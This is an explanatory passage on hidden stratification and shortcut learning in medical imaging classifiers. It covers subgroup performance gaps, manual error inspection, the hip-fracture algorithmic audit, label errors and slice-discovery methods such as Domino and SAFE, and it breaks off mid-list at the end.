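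Oakden-Rayner and colleagues used schema completion to find a gap of similar size in MURA, a collection of X-rays of shoulders, arms and hands labelled only "normal" or "abnormal". They trained a network on 13,942 cases and tested it on 714. The overall AUC was 0.91, but it was 0.98 for images with metal implants and 0.76 for degenerative joint disease, such as arthritis. The same method also exposed weak subgroups in a set of hip X-rays.

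The signs of degenerative joint disease are subtle on an X-ray, while metalwork is very bright and hard to miss. The labels were also poor. Radiologists had produced them during routine work and marked only 60% of the degenerative cases as abnormal, perhaps because they tend not to mention findings of little importance. Rarity cannot explain the classifier's weaker performance on degenerative disease, which made up 43% of the abnormal cases, compared with only 11% for metalwork. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues doubt that this failure matters much to patients, since degenerative disease is rarely urgent or unexpected. The AUC was almost the same for collapsed lungs without a drain, which are more dangerous to miss, so the size of a performance gap is a poor guide to its danger.

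### What clustering recovered

To test whether software could have found these subgroups, Oakden-Rayner and colleagues used k-means, a standard algorithm that divides points into k groups around k centres. Each point represented an image by the numbers the network computes just before its final output. They tried values of k from 2 to 5 and, for each, considered only clusters of more than 100 images and picked the two whose error rates differed most. They kept the pair whose centres were furthest apart, then checked how many members of each known subgroup each cluster contained.

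| Subgroup | Share of its class | Share of the high-error cluster | Share of the low-error cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest drains, among collapsed lungs | 80% | 17% | 84% |
| Bears, among carnivores | 20% | 36% | 6% |
| Forests, among outdoor scenes | 20% | 36% | 8% |
| Lamps, among household objects | 20% | 28% | 12% |
| Metalwork, among abnormal limbs | 11% | 29% | 26% |
| Degenerative disease, among abnormal limbs | 43% | 12% | 8% |

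Clustering worked well for chest drains. A radiologist who opened the high-error cluster would have seen collapsed lungs, almost none with a drain, and might have identified the problem within minutes. In MURA, the two clusters had nearly the same makeup, so clustering would have revealed neither the joint disease nor the metalwork. The test was also fairly easy because the team already knew which subgroups to look for. They say it remains to be seen whether such clusters help anyone find an unknown subgroup. *No Subclass Left Behind* (2020) proposed a more elaborate clustering method that also tries to correct the failures, and many other methods have followed.

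### Shortcuts in older X-ray models

The chest drain is a shortcut, and earlier work had shown that networks learn shortcuts easily. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. A network trained on NIH and Mount Sinai images had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from those two sources, but only 0.815 on images from Indiana.

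The model also did worse on each of the two training hospitals separately than on their pooled images, with an AUC of 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH. Pneumonia was far more common in the Mount Sinai images (34.2%) than in the NIH images (1.2%), so over 90% of the pneumonia cases came from Mount Sinai and about 80% of the other cases from NIH. Ranking the pooled cases only by which hospital took the image gives an AUC of 0.861, but that information doesn't help rank cases within a single hospital.

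To test this explanation, Zech and colleagues assembled five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. They kept the overall prevalence of pneumonia at 5% in every set but varied how the cases were divided between the hospitals.

| Prevalence at Mount Sinai | Prevalence at NIH | AUC at the same two hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
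| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The network trained on balanced data performed worst in internal testing but best on the Indiana images. This is good evidence of a shortcut, because the sets differed by design only in how prevalence was split. The Indiana figures are imprecise, since only 39 of those images showed pneumonia, and performance did not drop significantly in two of the study's five comparisons between internal and external testing. Some of the natural difference in prevalence also came from labelling, because the Mount Sinai labels counted pneumonia as present whenever a radiologist's report mentioned it as a possibility.

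A separate network could identify the source of more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. It could use the metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left or right, but most regions of the image were enough on their own to identify the hospital. Training a model at a single hospital would not necessarily avoid this problem, because a network could also distinguish Mount Sinai's portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department without a single mistake, and pneumonia was more common on the wards. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and one stored its images with the colours inverted. Zech and colleagues only noticed this when they looked through the images by hand.

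The problem was more extreme during the COVID-19 pandemic. Many research teams quickly built models to detect the disease on chest X-rays, often taking positive images from one source and negative images from another. Anything that distinguished the sources therefore predicted the label. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, built a model representative of dozens of published ones and made small changes to it. According to Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, they audited hundreds of models in this way and classified thousands of X-rays. Performance dropped on new datasets. Using explanation methods, they found that the models were responding to confounding features and not signs of disease.

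External validation (testing a model on data from somewhere else) exposed both failures, but DeGrave and colleagues warn that it is not enough. A model that relies on a shortcut will still pass if the shortcut also holds at the new hospital. The chest drain is probably one of these shortcuts, because doctors everywhere drain collapsed lungs. In 2018, Zech and colleagues predicted that a model trained on NIH images might clear emergency patients because they did not have a chest drain yet.

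Later work suggests that whether shortcuts appear depends largely on how people assemble the data. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes software "detectives", each of which checks whether one property of an image predicts the label. Sharpness and contrast predicted the label in COVIDx, an early public collection assembled by computer scientists, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* still lists shortcut learning as a major reason the first year of the pandemic produced no clinically viable imaging models, and notes that adding more data does not necessarily help.

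### A commercial model without the failure

Some models can detect a pneumothorax without depending on chest drains. *Do comprehensive deep learning algorithms suffer from hidden stratification?* (Seah, Tang and colleagues, BMJ Open, 2021) tested commercial software that detects 124 findings on chest X-rays. Three specialist radiologists labelled 2,557 examinations from Australia and the US. The AUC for a simple pneumothorax was 0.981 overall and 0.986 in patients without a drain. A model that relied on drains could hardly have scored so high on images without them. For a tension pneumothorax, an emergency in which trapped air pushes the heart and windpipe aside, the AUC was 0.997. No subgroup scored below the whole test set by more than the study's margin of 0.05.

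Seah and colleagues attribute this to the training labels, which marked drains as a separate finding and so made the network less likely to confuse a drain with a collapsed lung. The largest drop, to 0.968, was in patients who were lying or half sitting, the only one of the four subgroups that the labels did not cover. Seah and colleagues call this circumstantial evidence, since a collapsed lung is also harder to see when the patient is lying down.

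Annalise.ai, which makes the software, funded the study, and nine of the eleven authors worked for the company or were on secondment to it. Oakden-Rayner, one of the other two, declared no competing interest. The company now sells its products under the name Harrison.ai.

The test has weaknesses regardless of who funded it. The images came from the same population as the training data, so the study cannot rule out that the software relies on a shortcut specific to those hospitals. Only 65 of the simple pneumothorax cases had no drain. Even if the software had detected all 65, the upper 95% confidence limit on its miss rate would have been about 5%, by the rule of three. The margin was also generous. A drop in AUC from 0.981 to 0.931 would have counted as acceptable, even though the software would then have ranked more than three times as many pairs of patients in the wrong order.

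One network had a 17-point gap on cases without drains and another had none, so hidden stratification depends on the particular model and its training data. A hospital therefore has to check for it in the product it plans to buy.

### Mammograms, skin lesions and ribs

More recent studies have found similarly uneven performance in other tasks. Woo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification*, trained a network to tell suspicious patches of a mammogram from normal ones and tested it on 13,390 patches from 5,404 patients. Overall, the network had an AUC of 0.975 and missed 7% of suspicious patches. Among patches with architectural distortion, where the tissue looks pulled out of shape but often has no visible lump, the AUC was 0.914 and the network missed 19%. About 3% of the distortions in the test set were cancer,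 compared with 0.5% of the masses.

The abstract says that distortions increased the risk by a factor of only 1.037, which cannot be right if the miss rate more than doubled. Woo and colleagues calculated this factor from an odds ratio of 2.58. The conversion requires the miss rate among the other patches, but they seem to have used those patches' share of the sample. Using the miss rate gives a factor of about 2.3.

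False alarms followed a different pattern. Their odds were 2.4 times as high in dense breasts as in almost entirely fatty ones, and 3.9 times as high in extremely dense ones. Age also seemed to affect false alarms when Woo and colleagues looked at it alone, but the effect disappeared once they accounted for density, which falls with age. An auditor who checked one feature at a time might have wrongly blamed age. The study covers only one component of a screening system at a single institution. A "miss" means that the classifier disagreed with the radiologist who flagged the patch, and most of the patients never had a biopsy.

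In *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues used software to form the subgroups. On chest X-rays, it found groups with less than 60% accuracy, while most groups were near 90%. Sorting the same images by age, sex and other recorded attributes did not reveal any group with accuracy that low. On skin lesions, it found a group of 738 images with only 5% accuracy.

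These figures are less alarming than they look. Only 17 of the 738 lesions were malignant, so nearly all the errors were false alarms. The software groups images partly by the classifier's own output, so it can put lesions that the classifier called malignant into one group. Where cancer is rare, most such calls are wrong even for a good classifier. The chest X-ray groups did not match any recorded attribute well, so a hospital could not easily tell which patients to send to a human reader.

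*Computed Tomography-Verified Deep Learning Model for Rib Fracture Prediction and Complication Association* reports an AUC of 0.874 for a model that detects broken ribs on chest X-rays, with acceptable performance in "most" clinically relevant subgroups. The subgroups where it fell short matter more for safety. *Smart Lies and Sharp Eyes*, a review of AI in cancer pathology, recommends that developers always report sensitivity and specificity for each subgroup, with confidence intervals.

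### Missing patients and unknown harm

Re-examining a test set can only reveal failures on cases it contains. If it has no patients with a certain implant, no method of sorting the images will show how the classifier handles them. Other subgroups are present but can't be identified because nobody recorded the feature that defines them. *Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology* therefore says the necessary metadata should be available from the start. A radiologist could add the missing labels for chest drains, which are visible on an X-ray, but not for a patient's income or medical history.

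Labels taken from doctors' reports can also hide a classifier's errors. If the original radiologist missed a collapsed lung, the dataset lists that patient as healthy, and a classifier that also misses it is scored as correct. A second reader would be most useful in these cases. Seah and colleagues reduced this problem by giving their radiologists later X-rays and any CT reports, though they concede that some subtle cases may still have been missed.

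Old images also cannot show whether a classifier would harm patients. The doctors who treated the patients in CXR-14 never saw the network's output, so its misses harmed no one. In use, the harm would depend on how many misses doctors caught, which cannot be estimated from an AUC of 0.77. Oakden-Rayner and Dunnmon, in *Improving Medical AI Safety by Addressing Hidden Stratification*, share Liu and colleagues' concern about automation bias. Zech and colleagues conclude that developers have to test such systems prospectively, at a variety of hospitals and in real use.

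## How errors are inspected by hand before deployment

The radiologist who discovered the chest-drain problem did so by looking at a network's errors one at a time. Anyone who knows the subject can inspect errors in this way, often with nothing more than a spreadsheet. An inspector does roughly the following:

1. Take a random sample of the classifier's errors on data it was not trained on, or all of them if there are few.
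2. View each error beside similar cases that the classifier got right.
3. Note what seems to have gone wrong, and sort the notes into categories.
4. Count the errors in each category.
5. Rank the categories by frequency and by the harm they could do.
6. Test each suspected failure mode on fresh cases.
7. Decide what to do about the ones that hold up.

### Counting causes

Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the Google Brain research group, recommends counting errors of a given type before working to fix them. In *Machine Learning Yearning* (2018), a handbook for developers, he gives the example of a cat detector with 90% accuracy that mistakes some dogs for cats. A team member wants to spend a month reducing this error. Ng advises first looking at about 100 misclassified images and counting the dogs, which takes less than two hours at a minute per image. If there are five, a perfect fix would raise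 accuracy to only 90.5%, but if there are 50, it could raise accuracy to 95%.

Ng compares several ideas at once in a table with a row for each image and a column for each suspected cause of error, such as "dog", "great cat" (lions and the like) or "blurry". An image can have more than one mark, so the columns' percentages can add up to more than 100%. The inspector usually thinks of new causes along the way, adds a column for each and rechecks the earlier images. Ng also tells developers to set aside some test cases that they score but never look at. If performance improves much faster on the cases they have looked at than on those set aside, they have probably tailored the classifier to the cases they have seen and need new ones.

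Ng wants to raise average accuracy, so he ranks causes mainly by how many errors a fix would remove. In a safety-critical application, severity can reverse that order. With the invented severities from the earlier hip X-ray example, if nobody catches the errors in time, 40 false alarms at a severity of 2 add up to 80 units of harm, while five missed fractures at a severity of 100 add up to 500.

A tally that covers only errors can also mislead. Suppose 8 out of 100 errors involve a metal implant. If 8% of all patients have implants, the classifier does no worse on them than on anyone else. If only 1% do, its error rate on them is eight times the average. In general, if a condition appears in a share a of the errors and a share b of all cases, and the overall error rate is E, then the error rate under that condition is

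E × a / b

To use Bayes' theorem, the inspector has to know how common the condition is among the cases the classifier got right, and someone usually has to label those cases to find out.

### The medical algorithmic audit

Liu and colleagues include manual inspection in their medical algorithmic audit, a five-stage process for hospitals and developers. They adapted the audit from a general framework that Raji and colleagues proposed in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020).

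In the scoping stage, the auditor writes down what the software is for and what it should achieve. Liu and colleagues use a hip-fracture detector as their example. When it reports a fracture, the hospital admits the patient under the orthopaedic team and books further scans if necessary. The detector is meant to speed up surgery and reduce unnecessary scans.

In mapping, the auditor follows the patient's path through the hospital to find the possible causes and effects of errors. The auditor then lists the possible failures in a failure modes and effects analysis and gives each a risk priority number. The hip-fracture audit scored severity from 1 (no injury) to 4 (possible injury or death), and occurrence from 1 (at most once in six months) to 4 (several times a day). It left out the detection score because staff could not easily detect most of the failures.

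Auditors commonly multiply an error's severity score by its frequency score. An error that happens twice a year and could kill someone (4 × 1) then gets the same product as a harmless glitch that happens several times a day (1 × 4). It would be safer to review every error with a severity of 4 separately, whatever its product.

Artifact collection means gathering the test data, earlier evaluations and records of how the data was collected. Liu and colleagues give the training data a low priority, because a network can make almost no errors on it and still do badly on other data. They also think auditors rarely need the program's code, because submitting new cases and seeing the outputs provides most of the benefit.

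In the testing stage of the audit, auditors inspect errors by hand, which Liu and colleagues call exploratory error analysis. They also score the software on subgroups listed in advance and do adversarial testing, changing the inputs to see what makes the software fail. In the reflection stage, they compare the results with the software's intended use and recommend a response.

Liu and colleagues leave open who should carry out the audit, but they would like developers and users to do it together. Hospitals usually cannot change the model as developers can, but they control how staff use it. Few people have both clinical and technical training.

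### Ten errors in 400 hip X-rays

*Validation and algorithmic audit of a deep learning system* (Oakden-Rayner, Gale and colleagues, 2022) reports the full audit of the hip-fracture detector. The team trained a network on 45,786 X-ray images of single hips from the Royal Adelaide Hospital in Australia, 4,861 of which showed a fracture. They tested it against five radiologists on 200 fractured and 200 unfractured hips.

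The model had an AUC of 0.994, compared with 0.969 for the radiologists. Part of this gap comes from the scoring. Radiologists could answer that a hip probably had a fracture but needed another scan, and the main analysis counted that answer as "no fracture". When the team counted these answers as positive, the radiologists' AUC rose to 0.985. The radiologists also worked without the patients' clinical details. Even so, the model was at least comparable to specialists on these images.

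The team had set the operating point at a score of 0.62, using development data, to match the best radiologist's sensitivity of about 95%. At this threshold, the model's sensitivity was 95.5% and its specificity 99.5%. It therefore missed nine fractures and raised one false alarm, for a total of ten errors in 400 images. (The article misprints the false alarm as a false negative.)

Before looking at the errors, the auditor, a radiologist, had listed subgroups by fracture location and by how far the broken ends had moved apart. The team also compared results by age and sex. None of the subgroup results looked alarming. The model ranked cases less well than the radiologists only for subtle fractures (AUC 0.964 against 0.982), but there were only nine of those.

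The hidden stratification research by Oakden-Rayner and colleagues had already tested the same model on more fractures.

| Type of fracture | Number | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| All fractures | 643 | 0.981 |
| Subtle | 38 | 0.900 |
| Cervical (through the neck of the thigh bone) | 81 | 0.911 |
| Severely displaced | 228 | 0.996 |

The model missed about 10% of subtle fractures, compared with 2% of all fractures. This weakness matters because subtle fractures are a main reason doctors miss a broken hip on the first X-ray, and the team built the model partly to reduce those misses. The 2022 study reports a lower overall sensitivity, 94.5%, on almost the same number of fractures, so the earlier figures presumably come from a lower threshold.

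None of the listed subgroups covered bone disease. When the radiologist reviewed all ten errors, hips with abnormal bones or joints seemed to come up too often. The radiologist then searched the 400 images and found six such hips, with either Paget's disease, which disrupts the normal renewal of bone, or a severely deformed femoral head (the ball of the hip joint). The model was wrong on three of the six, missing two fractures and raising its only false alarm. These hips made up 1.5% of the images but 30% of the errors, so the formula above gives an error rate of 2.5% × 30 / 1.5, or 50%.

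Three errors in six cases give only a rough estimate of the true error rate, with an exact 95% confidence interval of about 12% to 88%. Chance is still an unlikely explanation. If the ten errors had fallen at random, a particular group of six hips would have contained three or more of them about once in 4,600 tries. This figure overstates the evidence, because the radiologist chose the group after seeing the errors, and nobody can say how many other patterns would have seemed just as notable. But even after a Bonferroni correction, the result would remain statistically significant unless there were more than 200 such patterns.

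One of the remaining errors was a missed fracture with the bone plainly out of place, which any doctor would expect to spot. The subgroup scores did not reveal this error. For moderately and severely displaced fractures, the model's AUC was 1.000 to three decimal places, which means it ranked practically all of them above the healthy hips. But a fracture can score higher than every healthy hip and still fall below 0.62, the threshold for reporting a fracture.

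The team tried to explain this miss with saliency maps, which colour the parts of an image that most influenced the output. The maps suggested that the model relied mainly on the inner edge of the thigh bone's neck, where radiologists also look for a smooth curve called Shenton's line. They often showed nothing along the outer edge, even when the break was obvious there. In the missed case, the displaced pieces happened to form a plausible curve, which may be why the model classified the hip as intact. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues say that a single error reveals little and that saliency maps have known failings. The curve explanation is a reasonable guess that could be tested on more displaced fractures. The other six errors, all missed fractures, showed no obvious pattern.

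### What external validation added

The team also tested the model on 81 hips from Stanford University Medical Center in California, 40 of them fractured. The AUC was 0.980, which was not significantly different from the result in Adelaide. But at the same threshold of 0.62, sensitivity fell from 95.5% to 75.0%. The model missed ten of the 40 fractures and produced no false positives. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues say the drop in sensitivity would make the model clinically unusable there.

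To get sensitivity above 95% again, the team had to lower the threshold to 0.0001, at which specificity was 87.8%. The cause of the shift in scores remains unknown, and Oakden-Rayner (2021) admits to having no reasonable explanation for it in *Closing the implementation gap in pre-deployment medical AI study design*, a thesis that includes an earlier version of the study. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it can stay stable while sensitivity and specificity change, although Oakden-Rayner writes that, at face value, they should be fairly stable too. If every Stanford image had scored a thousand times lower than a similar image from Adelaide, the AUC would have been the same, but the model would have missed every fracture at the same threshold.

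Inspecting the Adelaide errors could not have revealed this problem, because it did not occur in Adelaide. The Stanford test was unlikely to reveal the problem with diseased bones, since its 81 hips would have included only about one such case if they were as common there as in the Adelaide images.

In the University of Adelaide's press release *Algorithmic audit for safer medical AI systems* (2022), Oakden-Rayner says that the missed obvious fracture and the cluster of abnormal bones "were only detected via audit". That is fair, since neither appeared in the overall scores or the listed subgroups. But external validation revealed a more dangerous problem, the shift in scores that left a quarter of the fractures at Stanford undetected. Diseased bones accounted for two missed fractures out of 200 in Adelaide.

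### Failure modes that a sample misses

An inspector will rarely see a pattern in a single error, and two similar errors can easily be a coincidence. Suppose it takes three. If a failure mode causes a share q of all errors and the inspector looks at n of them, the chance of seeing it at least three times is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ − nq(1 − q)ⁿ⁻¹ − [n(n − 1)/2] × q²(1 − q)ⁿ⁻²

| Share of errors due to the failure mode | 10 errors inspected | 100 errors inspected | 300 errors inspected |
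|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01% | 8% | 58% |
| 2% | 0.1% | 32% | 94% |
| 5% | 1% | 88% | over 99.9% |
| 10% | 7% | 99.8% | over 99.9% |
| 30% | 62% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

An inspector who looks at 100 errors therefore has about a two in three chance of missing a failure mode that causes 2% of all errors. This doesn't matter for Ng's purposes, because fixing that failure mode would hardly change the average. In a hospital, however, those 2% could be the errors that kill people. The table is also optimistic, because it assumes that the inspector recognises the pattern whenever it appears three times.

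The hip-fracture audit had only ten errors to examine. It could find the problem with diseased bones because that problem caused 30% of them, and even a problem that common would produce at least three examples in a sample of ten only 62% of the time. The team reported no other obvious subgroups, but with so few errors, this is almost no evidence against failure modes that cause a tenth of the errors or less.

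The review covered only the ten errors in the 400-image set, although more were available. The 400 images came from a larger validation set of 4,577 hips, 640 of them fractured, on which the model had a sensitivity of 94.5% and a specificity of 99.1%. That is about 70 errors, roughly half of them missed fractures. The smaller set was kept small because busy radiologists had to read every image in it, but this does not limit how many errors an auditor can inspect.

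Inspectors are also more likely to find rare failure modes if they don't sample errors purely at random. They can review every missed fracture before the false alarms, or start with the errors in which the model was most confident. Either choice makes the tally unrepresentative, so they need a separate random sample to estimate how common each cause is. Some failure modes will still be too rare to appear among the errors at all, and finding those requires searching for new cases.

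### Are the findings reliable?

One radiologist in the hip-fracture study helped plan it, labelled the validation data, defined the fracture subgroups, reviewed the errors and decided which hips counted as abnormal. Another radiologist might have noticed something else or defined "severe deformity" differently, perhaps leaving out one of the three errors. With only six cases, that would have lowered the error rate from 50% to 40%. Readers may object that such findings are subjective and rest on too few cases to support any conclusion.

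Oakden-Rayner and colleagues accept that their audit may not be statistically reliable, but reply that an audit is meant to discover possible sources of poor performance, not to demonstrate a statistically robust effect. Liu and colleagues want auditors to confirm any pattern in a large enough sample.

In principle, this reply is a good answer to the worry about false leads, because a false lead wastes only the time it takes to check. It is a weaker answer to the worry about missed failure modes, because nobody has a reason to test for a fault that the audit didn't suggest. It also requires auditors to follow up. Until someone does, the "50%" is a reason to collect more cases, but a hospital can't plan around it as an error rate.

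The follow-up would have taken fairly little work, since twenty new hips with abnormal bones would have been enough. A model with a true error rate of 2.5% on such hips would get three or more of the twenty wrong only about 1% of the time, while one with a rate of 50% would almost certainly get that many wrong. The 4,177 validation images outside the reader study would have contained about 60 such hips if they were equally common there, though the patients were younger on average and may have had fewer. A radiologist would have needed to look through those images for signs of bone disease.

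How often inspectors' hypotheses turn out to be correct is a matter for experiments, which the next section covers.

### Wrong labels and faulty tests

Sometimes an inspector examines an apparent error and finds that the classifier was right and the label was wrong. This happens more often as classifiers improve. Suppose a classifier is wrong on 1% of 10,000 cases, 1% of the labels are also wrong, and the two kinds of mistake are independent. With two categories, the classifier and the label will disagree on about 198 cases, and the label will be wrong in about half of them. About one other case will be counted as correct because the classifier and the label are both wrong and therefore agree.

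For *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021), Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller searched ten widely used test sets of images, text and audio for wrong labels. Software flagged labels that conflicted with a model's predictions, and paid workers then checked them and confirmed that about half were wrong. The researchers estimate that at least 3.3% of labels were wrong on average across the ten sets, and at least 6% in the validation set of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs used to compare image classifiers. On the images with corrected labels, some smaller networks did better than larger ones that had beaten them on the original labels.

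In *When Does Dough Become a Bagel?*, Vasudevan and colleagues (2022) reviewed by hand every remaining mistake made by a few top ImageNet models. Nearly half turned out not to be mistakes, so the models were better than their scores suggested. But about 40% were obviously wrong to a human reviewer, and the team collected 68 images with such major errors into a separate test.

Tests without labels can have similar faults. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems in which a language model tries to fix a piece of software, and automatic tests check whether the fix works. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed to solve, which found that at least 59.4% of them had tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole set, so programming well was not enough to get a perfect score.

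Ng points out that checking labels only on apparent errors biases the evaluation, because developers correct the labelling mistakes that count against the classifier and leave those that count in its favour. Inspectors can avoid this by also checking a sample of the apparent successes, ideally without knowing the classifier's answers.

Wrong labels probably had little effect on the hip-fracture results. The team checked X-ray reports against later scans and surgical records for at least six months, and surgery confirmed 91.4% of the fractures. Few datasets have labels this good, and an inspector with weaker labels may need a second expert before calling anything an error.

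### Acting on a finding

Once developers confirm a failure mode on new cases, they can retrain the model with more examples of the kind it gets wrong. If they have no more examples, they can give extra weight to the few in the training data or simulate new ones. Experiments on deliberate failure search can test whether this works. Retraining produces a new model, so developers need to run new tests on it.

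Moving the threshold is quicker, and it helps when a model makes too many errors of one type. It would have helped at Stanford, but the team chose the threshold of 0.0001 after seeing the results on the same 81 hips, so a hospital would have to confirm the value on its own patients. It would not solve the problem with diseased bones, where the model missed two fractures and raised one false alarm. A lower threshold might catch the fractures but would not remove the false alarm.

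A hospital can also restrict the model to cases it handles well. Liu and colleagues suggest excluding deformed hips if further monitoring confirms the failure mode. This requires someone to recognise those hips before the model is used on them, and it can leave some patients with a worse service than others. Restrictions can also exclude many patients. The hip-fracture model already excludes hips with metal implants, which made up 18,981 of the 69,344 hips (27%) in the Adelaide data.

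Khokhar and colleagues propose that developers let the model abstain on doubtful cases instead of excluding whole groups. They judge such designs by the share of errors that the model turns into abstentions and the share of abstentions that would have been errors.

The Stanford results give a rough idea of what abstention could do. Suppose the model reported a fracture for scores above 0.62, reported none for scores below 0.0001 and referred everything in between to a radiologist. Judging by the published sensitivities and specificities, it would have referred about 14 of the 81 hips, nine of them fractured. Missed fractures would have fallen from ten to one, a 90% reduction in errors, and 64% of the referrals would have been justified. The share of justified referrals would be lower in an emergency department, where about 14% of hips are fractured instead of half. Out of 1,000 hips there,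 a radiologist would have to read about 136, of which about 32 would be fractured.

These figures come from very few cases and a range chosen after the fact. To catch confident errors from a known failure mode, developers can add a separate check on the input, such as a program that stops the model from answering when it recognises diseased bone. In tests of nine designs, Khokhar and colleagues found input checks a good choice for systems that can tolerate more refusals. Trying backup classifiers in turn worked better when accuracy was the priority.

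When a classifier gives no answer, a hospital can ask a radiologist, and a train can stop. Khokhar and colleagues note that an aircraft cannot simply shut down its equipment, so its designers must find a way to continue safely without the answer.

If none of these measures is enough, the developers can withhold the model, or a hospital that already uses it can withdraw it. Liu and colleagues recommend agreeing in advance on a minimum performance level below which use stops at once, because the decision is harder to make under pressure. They add that sudden withdrawal can itself harm patients if staff depend on the software. The hip-fracture team did not face this problem because no hospital was relying on their model yet. They planned to test it next in a randomised controlled trial.

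## Experiments on software and people that look for patterns in errors

In the hip-fracture audit, the radiologist formed a hypothesis about diseased bones from only three errors. A single audit cannot show how often such hypotheses are right. To measure this, researchers have deliberately built failures into models to test whether software can find them, and have asked groups of people to interpret the same errors with and without help.

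Most of the software does slice discovery. Like the k-means test on chest X-rays, it groups similar cases and picks out the groups with many errors for a person to interpret.

### How Domino groups errors

Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, describe a method with three steps: embed, slice and describe.

In the embedding step, a separate model turns each test case into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that similar cases get similar numbers. For photographs, Domino uses CLIP, a model trained on images paired with text. CLIP also embeds phrases, so the embedding of a photograph of a dog on a beach should be close to the embedding of the phrase "a dog on a beach".

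The slicing step fits a mixture model, which treats the data as if each case came from one of several hidden groups. Group j has a share pⱼ of the cases. Its embeddings z follow a normal distribution with mean μⱼ and covariance Cⱼ, and it has its own probabilities for each label y and each classifier output ŷ. Domino looks for the values that maximise

Σᵢ log Σⱼ pⱼ × N(zᵢ; μⱼ, Cⱼ) × [P(yᵢ | j) × P(ŷᵢ | j)]^γ

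A standard algorithm, expectation-maximisation, does this by alternately estimating how likely each case is to belong to each group and re-estimating the groups from their likely members.

The exponent γ sets how much the labels and outputs affect the grouping. If γ is 0, the groups depend only on what the images look like. If γ is very large, they approach the cells of the confusion matrix, such as "all missed fractures". At intermediate values, a group tends to contain cases that look alike and that the classifier gets wrong in the same way. For example, if the classifier relies on chest drains to detect collapsed lungs, the cases without a drain share an appearance, a positive label and a negative output. Domino then picks the groups where labels and outputs differ most.

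To describe a group, Domino averages the group's embeddings and subtracts the average embedding of its most common class. This removes what all members of the class have in common. Domino then searches a long list of phrases for the one whose embedding best matches the result.

### Finding planted failures

Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino on 1,235 constructed problems, each with a dataset, a model and at least one subgroup on which the model was known to do badly. The data were photographs, chest X-rays and 12-second recordings of brain activity. The researchers created weak subgroups by making them rare, mislabeling some of their members, or making the label correlate with another feature that the model could use as a shortcut. Some models were trained on these data. Others were simulated with random errors outside the planted subgroup, so there was probably no other failure to find.

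Domino recovered the planted subgroup in 36% of the problems, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. For photographs, the phrase it ranked first was the subgroup's name or a synonym in 35% to 41% of cases, depending on the type of failure.

With trained models and photographs, embeddings from CLIP or another large image model did nearly 15 points better than the classifier's own internal features, which earlier methods had often used. This fits the earlier worry that a classifier's features cannot separate cases that it does not distinguish. The gap was much smaller for shortcuts, presumably because a model that relies on a shortcut has to represent it.

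On problems involving shortcuts, Domino's mixture model did worse than a baseline that divided the cases into the cells of the confusion matrix. If a shortcut is strong, most of the missed positives may lack it, so a plain list of false negatives would already contain the pattern. The radiologist who discovered the chest-drain problem did so while looking at such a list.

The usual score for these methods is precision at 10, the share of a group's ten most typical members that belong to the planted subgroup. This score is generous because it counts only the group that best matches the planted subgroup, which a person who doesn't know the answer could not identify, and ignores every case after the first ten. Eyuboglu and colleagues themselves warn that such tools could give developers a false sense of security, and say standard tests on representative, accurately labelled data are still needed.

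### Clusters of errors from in-vehicle cameras

Grouping errors can help car makers meet safety standards, which require them to identify the situations in which a system might be unsafe and to plan countermeasures. *Black-box Safety Analysis and Retraining of DNNs based on Feature Extraction* (Attaoui, Fahmy and colleagues, 2022) tested a method called SAFE on six networks. Four came from systems under development at IEE Sensing, which makes in-vehicle monitoring systems. These four estimate where a person is looking, whether their eyes are open, how their head is turned and where their facial features are.

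SAFE clusters only the images that the network got wrong. It extracts features with a network trained on everyday photographs, reduces them to 256 numbers per image, and groups images with similar features using DBSCAN, an algorithm that can form clusters of any shape. An engineer then looks at a few images from each cluster. For the gaze network, a typical run produced 25 clusters from about 5,600 errors. Viewing five images per cluster would cover 125 images, or about 2% of the errors. For the open-eye network, which made only about 490 errors, the same procedure would cover 26% of them.

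Simulators generated the images for these four networks, so the researchers knew the exact gaze angle or head position in each image. They listed values likely to cause errors, such as a gaze on the border between two categories or a head turned so far that part of the face is hidden. For the three networks where this was possible, between 86% and 100% of the clusters in a typical run centred on at least one such value. The clusters covered between 64% and 92% of the listed values.

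These figures are good evidence that the clusters are tidy, but weaker evidence that they reveal the causes of errors. SAFE leaves out the images that the network got right, so a cluster may only reflect a common kind of image. The head-position network was also only 44% accurate, so it made more than 1,500 errors on 2,825 test images, far more than a network close to release normally would.

Attaoui and colleagues also asked 19 PhD students to identify what the images in a cluster had in common. Seventeen answered correctly when shown five images, 16 when shown ten, and 14 when shown 15. The decline could easily be due to chance, but a larger sample is also more likely to include an image that doesn't fit and misleads the viewer. The students picked their answers from a list, which is easier than coming up with a description.

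### Medical reports and named concepts

An X-ray usually comes with a written report and a record of how it was taken, and software can use these as well. Liu, Bhatia and Fetit (2026), in *A Multimodal Slice Discovery Framework for Systematic Failure Detection and Explanation*, extended Domino to such data. They planted three failures in chest X-ray classifiers:

- a shortcut based on medical devices in a detector of collapsed lungs
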